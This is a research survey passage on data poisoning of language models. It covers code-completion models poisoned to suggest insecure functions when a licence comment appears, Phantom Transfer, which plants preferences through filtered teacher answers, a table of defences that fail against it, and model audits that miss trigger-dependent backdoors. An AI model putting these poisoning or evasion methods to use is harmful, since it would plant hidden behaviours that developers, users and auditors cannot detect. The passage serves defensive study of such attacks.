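In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) tested a detector from image research on a language model for code. They poisoned the training data of code-completion models so that the models suggested insecure Python functions to a chosen group of developers. The trigger was a comment, such as a licence notice, that already appeared in those developers' files.

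A tool that scans code for known weaknesses could find poisoned files that contained the insecure function itself, so the attacker hides one word of the function's name. Suppose the notice ends in "license.txt" and the insecure function is "send_file". Each poisoned file has a random word in place of "txt" and another in place of "file", with a fixed rule linking the two. The model learns the rule, so when the real notice contains "txt", it fills in "file". The scanner Semgrep found none of the weaknesses planted by this attack or a simpler version of it.

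Spectral Signatures did better on a model with 350 million parameters. For all but one type of attack, deleting the 2% of the data with the highest outlier scores removed more than half of the poison, and deleting about 3% removed 80%. The exception was an attack whose trigger contains numbers that determine which words the model copies from the file. Removing 80% of that attack's poison required deleting more than 60% of the data.

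Removing half of the poison may not achieve much. When Rubel and colleagues varied the poison rate for the simpler attack, the model suggested the insecure file function in 66% of completions at a 2% poison rate, 64% at 1%, and 13% at 0.2%. A defender would have to remove nine-tenths of the poison to get from 2% to 0.2%. Repairing the trained model was more effective in this case. After the researchers removed rarely active neurons and fine-tuned the model on clean code, the share of completions with the insecure function fell from 66% to 12%, about the same as without the trigger.

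### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues modified subliminal learning so that it works across model families, which makes it a broader threat than if it worked only between models that share a base. They told a teacher model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer the Alpaca prompts concisely. They then deleted every answer that matched one of about 100 search patterns for the target or in which another model detected any positive feeling towards it. The remaining short answers looked harmless. For example, the explanation of an API was "A software intermediary."

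Students trained on these answers still came to favour the target. The researchers gave each student 50 versions of a prompt such as "Name your favourite ..." and counted how often it named the target. Students almost never named the target if their teacher had not been instructed to love it. The attack worked for most combinations of teacher, student and target, including GPT-4.1 trained on answers from Google's Gemma 3.

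The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target, in per cent, after several defences had processed the training data.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 10% at random | 66 | 78 | 59 | 36 |
| Judge model that knows the attack and target | 46 | 68 | 55 | 32 |
| Rewrite every answer with another model | 32 | 24 | 22 | 52 |
| SPECTRE | 56 | 82 | 57 | 36 |
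| Spectral Signatures | 72 | 78 | 65 | 36 |
| Activation Clustering | 56 | 64 | 49 | 30 |
| Classifier trained on the actual poison | 34 | 56 | 0 | 36 |

None of the 11 defences in the study stopped the attack consistently. The judge model, GPT-5.1-mini, was given a full description of the attack and flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. The researchers call the effect of rewriting marginal, but in this table it more than halves the figure for three of the four targets. Rewriting had less effect on the larger GPT-4.1.

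The failures of Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE are weaker evidence against these methods than they appear. The methods normally analyse a model trained on the suspect data, but Draganov and colleagues applied them to vectors from a separate, general-purpose sentence model. The datasets were also entirely poisoned, so there was no clean majority from which to separate a poisoned minority, and any samples left after filtering were still poisoned.

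Confusion training would probably fail on a mixed dataset too, because every poisoned answer is a reasonable answer to its prompt. The poisoned examples have no separate trigger for the inference model to retain, so once the model can no longer do the ordinary task, it should fit these answers no better than clean ones.

An attacker has to supply more poison as the dataset grows, because the attack's strength depended on the share of poison in the dataset. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that the number of poison samples mattered. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. The attack is therefore easiest for someone who provides a whole synthetic dataset. The main experiments all used short answers, and the researchers did not formally test whether human readers notice anything.

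Using a small screening model is also a problem here, because it might learn too little of the trait to reveal the poison. When Draganov and colleagues poisoned Gemma 3 models of three sizes with 30 different targets, the attack shifted preferences for more targets in the 27-billion-parameter model than in the 12- or 4-billion-parameter ones.

Persona-vector projection, proposed in 2025, finds a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as flattery, and scores training examples by how far they lie along it. The defender has to name the trait in advance, so the method can't search for unknown traits. It was not among the 11 defences. A related experiment by Draganov and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this approach. They used such a direction to make a model write openly in favour of the target, and did not filter the result. Student models trained on this text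 named the target or something similar less than 20% of the time in most settings, well below the rates for the subtle answers. How strongly a text expresses a trait may therefore be a poor predictor of how well training on it transfers the trait.

### Screening the data or examining the model

There is still a good case for filtering training data as one layer of defence, because it happens before an expensive training run and stops many known attacks. The word-frequency filter and the judge model both failed against Phantom Transfer, but each caught all the poison in a dataset where the trigger was an odd word, "BadMagick". The informed judge also caught every example in two sets of seemingly innocent facts, one of which gave models a Hitler persona. An attacker who has to avoid such filters has fewer options and may need to poison a much larger share of the data.

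Defenders may need to examine the trained model because some behaviours may not be visible in any single training example and appear only after training combines thousands of faint signals. Sometimes they also have no access to the training data. *ToxScreen* (2026) deals with auditors in this position, either because they downloaded the model or because the attacker deleted the poison. It compares four methods for making a poisoned model reveal its backdoor. In one of its attacks, the model writes negatively about a person or organisation whenever the context involves them, with no special trigger word. The researchers found that some poisoned models scored very differently on tests of truthfulness and that poisoned models became easier to talk into breaking their rules. These side effects could warn an auditor who doesn't know the trigger, but the auditor would need a similar clean model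 for comparison.

Direct questioning exposed the simple form of Phantom Transfer in models trained to favour Reagan. When researchers asked these models questions such as "What's your favourite thing?", a judge model found something odd every time, compared with 30% of the time for an unpoisoned model. Petri, an automated tool in which one model questions another, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the unpoisoned one.

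The audits did much worse once the behaviour depended on a trigger. For this version, the researchers mixed 25,000 clean examples with 25,000 in which a Reagan-loving model had rewritten the prompts and a Catholicism-loving model had written the answers. The trained models favoured Catholicism mainly when a question mentioned Reagan, so an auditor who doesn't mention him will rarely see the behaviour. Filtering with the informed judge and rewriting every answer both failed to remove the effect, and neither direct questions nor Petri reliably exposed it afterwards.

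This attack got past both the data filters and the audits, so passing both doesn't prove a model is clean. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining these checks with records of where the data came from. They also suggest comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, which might reveal a change without the auditor having to guess the trigger.
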